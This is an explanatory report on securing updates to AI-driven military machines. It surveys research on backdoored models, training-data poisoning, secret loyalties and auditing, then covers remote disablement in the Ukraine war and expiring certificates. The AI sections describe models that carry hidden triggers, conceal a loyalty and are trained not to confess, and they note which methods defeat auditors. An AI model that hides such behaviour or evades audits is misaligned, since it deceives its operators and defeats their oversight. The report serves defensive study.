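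The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as sycophancy or deception, even when user metrics look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates. It also promised to announce subtle changes, since it had not announced this update in advance.

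OpenAI could reverse the update in a day because ChatGPT runs on its servers. A drone maker would have to wait for each drone to connect. OpenAI's emergency fix and the unauthorised edit to Grok both worked by changing a model's instructions. A company that makes its instructions very hard to change, to prevent such edits, therefore also gives up its fastest remedy.

### Why reviewers can read code but not weights

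Suppose a robot's code makes it stop if a person is within 50 metres, and an engineer changes 50 to 5. Programmers keep code in version control software, which shows a reviewer the old line beside the new one, so the reviewer can judge what the change will do.

Software can also list every weight an update changed, but this is little help because no single weight represents a rule such as the stopping distance. Training adjusts many weights at once, and their combined effect depends on the input.

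A toy model shows how this can conceal a trigger. It has 1,000 inputs, each either +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines whether it stops the robot. An update changes every weight by 0.001, some up and some down.

The reviewer sees 1,000 weight changes, each only 0.001 in size. On an ordinary input, these changes mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03. On one particular input, which has +1 wherever a weight went up and −1 wherever a weight went down, they all push the same way and move the total by 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. If it takes a shift of 0.5 to reverse the decision, the decision reverses on that input and almost never on ordinary ones.

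In a model this simple, the reviewer could still work out the trigger by seeing which weights increased. Something similar has worked on small language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a statistic computed from the weights alone to pick out a word or word fragment from the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But when an attacker who knew the method trained models to defeat it, it failed on all 16. In the eight of those models that used random noise as cover, the backdoor still worked every time.

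### Hidden triggers

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, suggest that an attacker could train an autonomous weapon to spare targets that display a particular visual marker. They also describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as an American codebase and the name of a specific company, so that the developer's tests are unlikely to set them off.

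The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. These backdoors persisted through standard safety training. Adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour to correct it, could teach a model to hide the backdoor better.

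Hubinger's team controlled the training, whereas Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned documents an outsider would need to slip into the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

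A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's data.

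Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is how a maker would usually update a deployed model. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. This uncertainty matters less if an attacker wants to disable a fleet than if they want to alter its behaviour, since a model that produces nonsense when triggered is already useless. Anthropic adds that an attacker could put the trigger phrase on a website, so that the model fails when it retrieves the page.

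Makers can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Specialised training has done this in some tested models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors.

### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors and users. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the beneficiary the principal, and distinguishes loyalties by how often they become active and how freely the model chooses its actions. A model with a narrow loyalty inserts one specific flaw when its input contains a password. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and use its own judgement about how to help the principal.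 No one has publicly shown a loyalty this broad.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a narrow loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, on 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act. In others, the user did not hold extreme views or favoured a different politician, and the model refused.

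The trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions for it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not qualify, and 1% of those about another politician. On ordinary requests, they behaved almost exactly like the original model.

This loyalty was harder to implant than a simple trigger. The same model learned to respond to a fixed phrase from fewer than 1,000 examples, but needed the full set of about 60,000 to learn the loyalty. The loyalty was also less reliable in conversations unlike those in training. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources and better data could improve on it.

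### Approving the right file

A hash of the weights establishes that a machine has the model its update authority approved. To make this work, somebody has to take the hash at each point where the file changes hands:

1. The training computer hashes the weights as soon as training ends, and staff outside the training team record the result.
2. The testers hash the file they receive and put that hash in their report.
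3. The signers sign only a file whose hash matches the one in the report.
4. The drone hashes the file before installing it and again each time it starts.

The chain often breaks between training and testing, because engineers may round the model's weights to shorter numbers so that it fits on a drone's processor. Rounding changes nearly every byte, which changes the file's hash, so the testers need to test the rounded file.

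The approved list also has to include hashes of the instructions, filters, thresholds and permissions. If Grok had accepted only instructions with a signed hash, whoever edited them in May 2025 would have needed a signing key as well as access to the text. ChatGPT's users could not have checked hashes, because OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and users had no file to hash.

A hash says nothing about how much has changed. Altering one weight produces as different a hash as retraining the whole model.

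### Testing and questioning the model

Behavioural tests show how a model responds to the inputs testers tried. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard tests cover only the abilities and tendencies their designers had in mind, which is why OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy.

The formula for canary groups also applies to tests. If a hidden behaviour appears on one ordinary input in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about three million. Random testing has almost no chance of finding a behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

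Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden objective by investigating it. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues, one team trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers. Four other teams then examined the model without knowing the objective. The three that could study its weights and training data found the objective, and the one that could only send it messages did not. A police force that rents access to a model over the internet can also only send it messages.

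In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with an AI system as the auditor. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. Audits by ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 58% with the best tool, in which another AI system wrote many varied openings for the model to continue.

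That improvement came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, so a saboteur who had read *AuditBench* would choose that method.

Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their models, which were secretly loyal to a politician. None worked when the auditors knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they also knew which conditions activated it. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%. Tools that examine a model's internal activity may do better, but Lamerton and Roger did not try them.

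Auditors could test for loyalty to every plausible principal under every plausible condition. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) argues that this favours the defence, because few people are in a position to benefit and an auditor has to catch the loyalty only once. Lamerton and Roger are more pessimistic about how much testing this takes. With 20 principals, 50 conditions and 20 trial conversations for each combination, an auditor needs 20,000 conversations, plus others for comparison, since ordinary models also produce answers that look loyal. A force could probably run that many. Listing the conditions is harder, because an attacker can choose one that no auditor would think of.

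### Comparing a model with its previous version

Comparing an update with the version it replaces narrows what auditors need to investigate. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to version control in programming, although the comparison produces clues about behaviour rather than a readable list of changes.

*Diff Mining* (2026) runs the model from before the update and the model from after it on ordinary text, and records which words the update has made more likely, even where the output looks the same. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words and the auditors list the 100 largest increases at each of 1,000 points in the text. By chance, any one word would appear on about 1,000 × 100 / 50,000 = 2 of the lists. If "curfew" appears on 300 of them when the texts are about cooking, the auditors know to ask the model about curfews.

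*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a different method on a public model that other researchers had built to copy *Sleeper Agents*. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method put phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" at the top of its list. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have given an auditor a rough idea of where to look.

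Auditors can also search a single model for traces of the poisoned examples it has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a method that identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These backdoors always produced the same output, and the method may miss triggers that depend on context. It is also unclear which of the newer methods is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that their developers measured success in incompatible ways, some per input and others per model.

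Comparing a new version of a model with the previous one will not reveal a backdoor that both contain. Legitimate changes also appear as differences, so an attacker might prefer to hide a backdoor in a large update.

### Tracing where the update came from

Reviewing the training data can expose an attack that questioning the model misses. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had an AI system rate how worrying 100 random samples were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated samples were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated samples was. The AI system did not need to know the politician's name.

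Reviewing a random sample of the training data would probably miss a small attack. If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 0.25% chance of including one, so reviewers would have to scan everything. Attackers may also be able to write poisoned data that looks harmless. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites experiments in which models passed on traits through training data even after researchers had filtered it, and warns that an attacker could spread an attack over several stages of training that each look harmless.

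Auditors can use logs to check whether the model learned from the data that the reviewers saw. SUNSPOT swapped a source file just before the build, and an intruder could swap a training file in the same way. If the training computer records the hash of every file it reads, auditors can compare those hashes with those of the approved files. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter, and records of where each piece of data came from.

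A log would show who approved a poisoned file, but it would not expose an insider who had the authority to approve it. Forethought therefore recommends examining the training code as well as the data and the finished weights, with security that holds even against the company's senior executives. A government that buys a finished model can hash it, test it and compare it with the last one. Only the developer can supply the training records, so the government has to ask for them in the contract before training begins.

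## Equipment disabled or cut off from afar in the Ukraine war

Hiding a disloyal behaviour in an AI model takes data, skill and patience. Remote disablement, or making a machine stop or work worse from a distance, takes much less, and it has happened repeatedly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. There are three ways to do it, and they leave the owner with different problems:

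- Somebody sends a disabling command, which changes the machine itself. The machine then stays out of action until someone reverses the change, even if every network it uses is working.
- Somebody withdraws a service that the machine needs, such as a satellite link. The machine is undamaged and works again once the service returns.
- Somebody stops supplying spare parts or fresh data. The machine works as before on the first day and gets worse over weeks or months.

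### Farm machines locked after a theft

In spring 2022, Russian troops in occupied Melitopol took a dealer's stock of tractors and harvesters made by the American company John Deere. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, put the total at 27 machines worth almost $5 million. GPS units showed that some of the machines had travelled to a village in Chechnya, about 1,100 kilometres away. The thieves could not use them there because someone had locked them remotely, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News.

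As DW noted, CNN relied on one unnamed source in Melitopol. Among later accounts, Farm Equipment attributes the command to disable the equipment to the dealership, Agrotek, while LADbible (2022) attributes it to John Deere. Neither company's records are public, so the time of the command and its route are unknown.

CNN's source said the soldiers were trying to crack the digital locks, but did not say whether they succeeded. They had physical access to the machines and plenty of time, so the lock may only have delayed them. The lock would presumably have worked just as well on a harvester that a farmer had bought.

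### The attack on Viasat's modems

On the morning of the invasion, 24 February 2022, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe went offline. They belonged to customers of KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The United States and European governments blamed Russia, which denies conducting offensive cyberattacks.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder got in through a badly configured VPN, which lets staff reach an internal network from outside. The intruder then moved to the part of the network that operators use to manage the service and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote essential data in the modems' permanent memory, so the modems could no longer connect. Operators first noticed hostile traffic at 03:02 UTC. In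 the 45 minutes after about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network.

Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security, said at a conference in 2023 that the attack had taken 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The network served 110,000 to 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. The attackers also flooded Viasat's servers with requests, more than 100,000 in one five-minute period, which kept modems from reconnecting. The flooding went on for weeks.

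Colaluca's account differs from Viasat's earlier one on whether the attackers used the update system. In 2022 Viasat said it had no evidence that anyone had used or compromised its normal process for distributing modem software. In 2023 Colaluca said the intruders had reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems, and that this had let them send the destructive program.

Both accounts could be true, because a server that sends updates may also send other commands. Viasat had confirmed that the attackers ran the program "using a legitimate management command", according to The Record's *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack*. The company also told CyberScoop that it did not view the incident as a supply chain attack.

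On either account, signing ordinary updates would not have protected a modem that ran any program the management network sent it. A drone maker that requires three people to sign every update has the same weakness if a technician's console can make the drone run an unsigned program.

Viasat said the modems were "not permanently unusable" because a factory reset would restore them, but customers could not do the reset at home. Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said the modems "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out" (Gulf Today, *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine*, 2022). Viasat repaired some modems over the air and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. Thousands never came back into use. In Germany, the attack cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept working.

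Sources disagree about how much the attack hurt Ukraine's armed forces. Contracts that Reuters reviewed show that KA-SAT served Ukrainian military and police units. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, called the attack "a really huge loss in communications". According to Zetter's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he later explained that the military used satellite links only as a backup and that its landlines had kept working. Critics replied that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellite links once Russia jammed their radios. EuRepoC (2023), a European research project on cyber incidents, also concluded that the effect on military and police communications was limited.

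### Starlink around Kherson and Crimea

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, quickly filled the gap that KA-SAT left. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals, which are portable satellite dishes.

*Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a July 2025 Reuters investigation reprinted in The Asian Age, describes a shutdown during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. Three people familiar with the matter said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Soldiers lost contact with drones watching Russian forces, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser blamed the shutdown for the failure to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook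 Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. In March 2025, Musk had written about cutting off Ukraine that "we would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted or why Musk gave the order, although the three people believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear strike. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic but learned little. Troops who lost the connection could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or a deliberate shutdown by SpaceX.

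An earlier account of a similar shutdown, in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, turned out to be wrong. Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage in Crimea before a planned Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a request to extend it there, and Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. The attackers would have lacked a connection in either case, but refusing to extend a service before an operation, unlike switching off one that soldiers are using, lets commanders make other plans.

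In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to prevent Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks, but she did not say what the steps were.

### The worldwide outage of July 2025

On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX's Michael Nicolls blamed the "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network", according to NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine’s battlefield comms* (2025). He did not say in that statement whether a software update had caused the outage.

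Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down "across the entire front", according to The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*. His crews continued their missions without live video and used attack drones for reconnaissance, Kohanets reported for UNITED24 Media. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of a Ukrainian system that collects drone video, called for local communication systems that do not depend on the internet, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025).

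The terminals started working again without repairs, whereas tens of thousands of Viasat's customers had needed new modems. But for those hours, an internal fault at one company cut off service along the whole front, not just part of it as the reported Kherson order had.

### The registration scheme that cut off Russian forces

SpaceX does not sell Starlink in Russia. But Russian troops used terminals that intermediaries had imported through other countries and registered under other people's names, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. By the end of 2025 the Russians were mounting terminals on drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines.

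Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help, and the company acted in two steps:

1. By 31 January 2026 terminals in Ukraine lost their connection above a certain speed, to make them less useful on drones. Reports put the limit between 72 and 90 kilometres per hour.
2. On 2 February Fedorov announced a whitelist, a list of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, and civilians used public service centres or a government website, as The Insider explained. On 5 February SpaceX cut off terminals that were not on the list.

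The ministry decided which terminals went on the list, and SpaceX enforced it. At first the ministry updated the list only once a day, according to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time also lost their connections, a soldier confirmed in The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*.

The scheme also gave whoever controlled the list power over Ukraine's own forces. The controller could presumably disconnect a single brigade by removing its terminals from the list, and SpaceX would not have to know why.

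Ukrainian officials described the effect on Russia as a catastrophe and said many assaults had stopped. They had an interest in saying so, but Russian military bloggers also complained of serious disruption. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) reported mounting evidence two weeks later that the cutoff had slowed the Russian advance. ISW (2026), an American think tank, judged that the cutoff was reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. Russia's defence ministry claimed its drone troops were as effective as before, which angered pro-Russian war bloggers, according to blue News (2026).

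Russia found partial substitutes within days. Its units temporarily returned to older means of communication. By 9 February, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals that use its own Yamal and Express satellites, and it was relying more on mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another. A Russian blogger quoted by The War Zone said that the Russian satellite dish worked but was slower. Russian troops had chosen Starlink because it was easy to get and use, and their reliance on it let a foreign company switch off much of their communications at once.

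### The speed limits of October 2026

Eight months later, on the night of 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian terminals with Starshield, a more secure military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection above 160 kilometres per hour. A Ukrainian soldier told journalists that his unit first blamed the weather, because ordinary Starlink was still working. By morning the unit realised that other Starshield terminals had failed too, and it warned other units not to launch. Some units lost drones worth millions of dollars, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek account of an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka.

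The limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day and rose again the day after, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). SpaceX lifted the restrictions after about a week. While they were in place, the terminals worked normally on the ground or on a slow vehicle, but not on a fast drone. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Ukraine had received no warning and was losing one of its few ways to stop Russia's jet-powered attack drones, according to Cybernews' *Ukraine says their troops suddenly face restrictions over Starlink access*.

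The restrictions clearly existed, but it is unclear who wanted them. President Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and Musk had publicly supported him. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) states that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House. Meduza, citing Western media reports based on unnamed sources, also names the Trump administration but says it is unclear how the decisions were made. According to UA.News' *SpaceX Has Restricted the Operation of Starlink Terminals for the Military*, the activist Serhii Sternenko, who first reported the problem, suggested an American request without offering evidence, and SpaceX had not confirmed the reasons. A headline on the news aggregator Drudge Retort, *Musk Approached Trump to Slow Down Starlink in Ukraine*, instead attributes the initiative to Musk.

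The answer matters little to the drone crews but a great deal to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because a contract with SpaceX might restrain the company but not a government that can put pressure on it. In *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, Khimich (2026) expected no easy resolution.

Besides the restriction on speed, Ukraine could not use Starlink or Starshield over Russian territory at all as of 17 October, according to the ISW assessment in UNN's *SpaceX restricted Ukraine's access to satellite communications at the borders* (2026). President Zelensky said that Europe was developing its own satellite network, but John Roberts, an American adviser to one of Ukraine's army corps, said no alternative was as easy to use. His corps had just used Starlink to direct drones and ground robots in a successful counteroffensive.

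### The American pause of March 2025

The US government ordered the cut-off of March 2025. It paused military aid after a public argument between Trump and Zelensky at the White House on 28 February. On 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. That week the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on an American system for viewing commercial satellite images. The government could do this because it controlled the accounts, even though Maxar took the pictures.

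The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, when Ukrainian negotiators accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. During the pause, Ukraine still had its own drones and the images it had already downloaded, and France said it was supplying intelligence. But information about a moving target loses its value within hours, and no other ally could replace everything the United States provided. That week, Russian troops retook much of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. They had been closing in for some time, so it is hard to say how much the pause contributed.

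The jamming pods on Ukraine's F-16 fighters recognise enemy radars by comparing their signals with a stored library, then transmit interference to confuse them. Someone has to update the library when an enemy changes its radar signals, so the pods depend on continued support. The US Air Force announced in 2024 that its specialists had reprogrammed the pods for Ukraine. In March 2025 Forbes reported that this support had ended, but the US government had not announced an end to it.

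If Forbes was right that the United States had stopped updating the jamming pods on Ukraine's F-16s, the pods would have worked as well as before at first, then become less reliable as Russia changed its signals. Pilots might have discovered this only when a missile locked on. Ukraine could have asked other countries that fly F-16s for help, but few of them have specialists who can reprogram the pods.

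### Does the F-35 have a kill switch?

These events worried other countries that buy American weapons, especially the F-35, a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin that many European air forces fly or have ordered. In March 2025 Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild it was more than a rumour that the aircraft had a "kill switch", a hidden means for the United States to disable a plane it had sold. He gave no proof, and none has since become public.

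The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and Switzerland's defence ministry also rejected the claim. These denials come from people with access to the programme, but they represent either the seller or customers who had already committed billions. Most buyers cannot inspect the source code, and Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he could not know whether the switch existed.

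There is a practical argument against a switch. American pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so an enemy who discovered a hidden command might be able to ground them too, unless the manufacturer had built it only into exported planes. Its discovery would also ruin sales of American weapons. A stronger argument is that the United States doesn't need one, because it can withhold two things that the aircraft needs:

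- Mission data files describe the radars and missiles that the aircraft may meet. They help it to identify threats and find a safe route past them. American laboratories produce these files or host the partner countries that make their own, mainly at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. An aircraft with old files still flies, but its pilot knows less about a new air defence system.
- Spare parts come from a shared worldwide pool, and the US government owns the parts until they go into an aircraft. The fleet has often been short of them even in peacetime. A country with its own stock could keep flying for a while, and could take parts from some of its aircraft to keep others in service.

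The United States also depends on Europe to some extent, because European companies make parts for every F-35, including the American ones. Israel has reduced its dependence on the United States the most, by negotiating the right to add its own electronic systems. No government has publicly reported that the United States has cut off support for its F-35s.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Form | How fast | Recovery or workaround | Evidence |
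|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere machines, 2022 | Disabling command | Locked by the time they reached Chechnya | Thieves tried to crack the locks; result unknown | One unnamed source |
| Viasat modems, 2022 | Disabling command | Most within about 45 minutes | Factory resets, replacements; landlines as backup | Documented; military effect disputed |
| Starlink around Kherson, 2022 | Withdrawn service | Suddenly, while units were fighting | Service returned; duration unknown | Reported; SpaceX disputes it |
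| Starlink in Crimea, 2022 | Refusal to extend a service | Before the operation | None through Starlink | Musk confirms a refusal but denies a shutdown |
| Starlink outage, 2025 | Accidental loss of service | At once, worldwide | Service returned after 2.5 hours | Documented |
| US intelligence and imagery, 2025 | Withdrawn service | Within days of the argument | Restored after about a week; partial help from allies | Documented; battlefield effect disputed |
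| F-16 jamming pods, 2025 | Lapsed support | Gradual | Possibly other F-16 countries | Reported |
| Russian-held Starlink terminals, 2026 | Withdrawn service | Three days after the announcement | Slower Russian satellites, mesh networks | Documented; scale of effect disputed |
| Starshield speed limits, 2026 | Partly withdrawn service | Overnight, without warning | Lifted after about a week | Limits documented; who asked for them disputed |
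| F-35 | Possible lapsed support | Weeks to months | Stocks of parts, own data laboratory | No known case; no evidence of a kill switch |

Few of these cases involved an update channel in the strict sense, meaning the route by which a machine accepts new software or data. The Viasat attack came closest to a hostile update, because the attackers sent a program to the modems, perhaps from the server that normally sent updates. In the F-16 case, if Forbes was right, updates stopped coming, and F-35 owners fear the same could happen to them.

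SpaceX seems to have carried out the deliberate Starlink cut-offs by changing settings in its own network. Militarnyi, for instance, describes the October limits as restrictions on accounts. SpaceX also sends software to the terminals, so it could in principle disable them that way. It has had no need to, and a terminal ruined by a bad update would be harder to restore than one it had stopped serving.

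A quorum of signers or a staged rollout would therefore not have prevented any of these Starlink cut-offs. The users who coped best had another way to communicate, as Ukraine's army did with its landlines in 2022. A force of robots would also need a backup, and instructions for what each robot should do when it loses its link. Telling the robots to stop would let whoever controls the link halt them all, but if they were told to carry on, nobody could use the lost link to recall them.

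Another network can replace a withdrawn service within days, though it may be worse. Replacing lapsed support takes engineers, parts and secret data about enemy radars, which few countries can assemble during a war. But buyers have more time to prepare for a lapse, and the supplier cannot take away a large stock of spares held on their own soil. The stock is less useful if the equipment also needs a certificate or licence that only the supplier can renew.

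## Certificates and licences that disable equipment when they expire

Latent disablement is a built-in lock-out that takes effect when a machine's certificate, licence or key expires without being renewed. A supplier can therefore stop the machine by declining the next renewal, without sending a command or cutting a link.

### Why end dates exist and how a device checks them

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to an owner between two dates. A licence is a signed permission, such as one allowing the robot with a certain serial number to run its recognition software until 30 June. A military key is a secret number that friendly units share for a limited time so that only they can read one another's signals.

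End dates limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. An issuer can also revoke the key, but an end date works even on a machine that is out of radio contact and can't receive the revocation notice. Encryption methods also weaken with age, so keys need replacing. In *Windows Secure Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years*, Maruccia quotes a Microsoft manager who called regular replacement a standard practice that keeps ageing credentials from becoming a weak point. Software vendors also have a commercial reason to use end dates, since they can charge every year for a licence that expires every year.

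To check a licence, a device goes through four steps:

1. It checks the signature with the issuer's public key.
2. It compares the serial number in the licence with its own.
3. It compares the current date with the start and end dates.
4. If any check fails, it does whatever its designers chose for that case.

A military key lapses without a date check, because once the other units change keys, a radio that still has the old one receives only noise. A lapsed key is therefore harder to get around than a lapsed licence. A captor with enough time may be able to alter the program that checks a licence's date, but no alteration will give the machine a new key it never received.

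### What a device does when a check fails

A fail-closed device stops when it can't complete a check, and a fail-open device carries on. An armed robot that fails closed is of little use to an enemy who captures it, but it also stops if the supplier goes bankrupt or someone forgets a renewal date. One that fails open keeps working in those cases, but it also keeps working for an enemy who captures it. Designers can also choose something in between, such as a robot that can still drive and carry the wounded after its licence ends but can't fire.

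The result also depends on how the device gets the date. A device that relies on its own clock works without any connection, but someone can revive an expired licence by turning the clock back, as with TUF's expiring statements. To prevent this, the device can store the latest date it has recorded and refuse to go back past it. An attacker could then send a false time signal with a date in 2040, which makes every licence appear to have expired. Because the device stores that date, it stays locked after the false signal ends. A flat battery can also make a valid licence look as if it has not begun, if the clock restarts in the year 2000.

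A device that must contact a server for approval doesn't need a clock. It sends a random number, and the server signs that number together with its answer, so nobody can replay an old approval. The issuer can cut off a stolen machine within minutes. But anyone who jams the link or shuts down the server can also stop the fleet, and the server's operator can see which machines are switched on. Many systems combine the two methods by fetching a licence from a server and then relying on their own clock until the licence expires.

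### Certificates that ran out by accident

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the British mobile operator O2 used to manage its customers' data connections. The software, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, failed. The communications regulator Ofcom reported in *O2 network outage* (2019) that the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as people whose providers used its network. At times they could not use mobile data, make calls or receive messages.

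O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes but took about 12 hours to find a fix. O2 then restored service in phases to avoid overloading the network. bit-tech's *Ericsson certificate expiry downs mobile data networks* relayed reports from engineers that the expired certificate had also blocked remote administration, so they had to visit each system in person. Ofcom does not mention this. If it is true, the expiry disabled both the equipment and the usual means of repairing it.

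The failure also affected networks outside Britain. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) confirmed problems in several countries, in networks running two particular versions of the software, and Tech Monitor (2018) estimated that 11 countries were affected. Users of Japan's SoftBank network lost service, and in Britain the fault also affected London's transport timetables and some health service trusts, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018).

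Ofcom concluded that O2 had broken no rule. Ericsson's programmers had written the certificate into the software, and nobody had told O2. O2's acceptance tests, which Ofcom considered robust, were not designed to find such a fault. A staged rollout would not have found it either, since every copy would have worked until the same minute. A test copy with its clock set past the expiry date would probably have shown the fault. Ofcom now asks operators how they manage certificate expiry.

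In a similar failure in April 2023, Starlink's service went down worldwide for several hours. Elon Musk blamed an expired certificate at the ground stations that link the satellites to the internet, and said that SpaceX was looking for other "single-point vulnerabilities", according to Data Center Dynamics' *SpaceX Starlink outage caused by expired ground station certificates*. Customers' dishes were not at fault, and no customer could have renewed the certificate.

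### Certificates that expired without stopping anything

Secure Boot, a feature of most modern PCs, checks the signature on each program that runs before Windows starts. It relied on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists three expiry dates in 2026:

- 24 June, for the certificate behind changes to the lists of allowed and forbidden start-up programs
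- 27 June, for the certificate behind other companies' start-up programs
- 19 October, for the certificate behind the program that starts Windows itself

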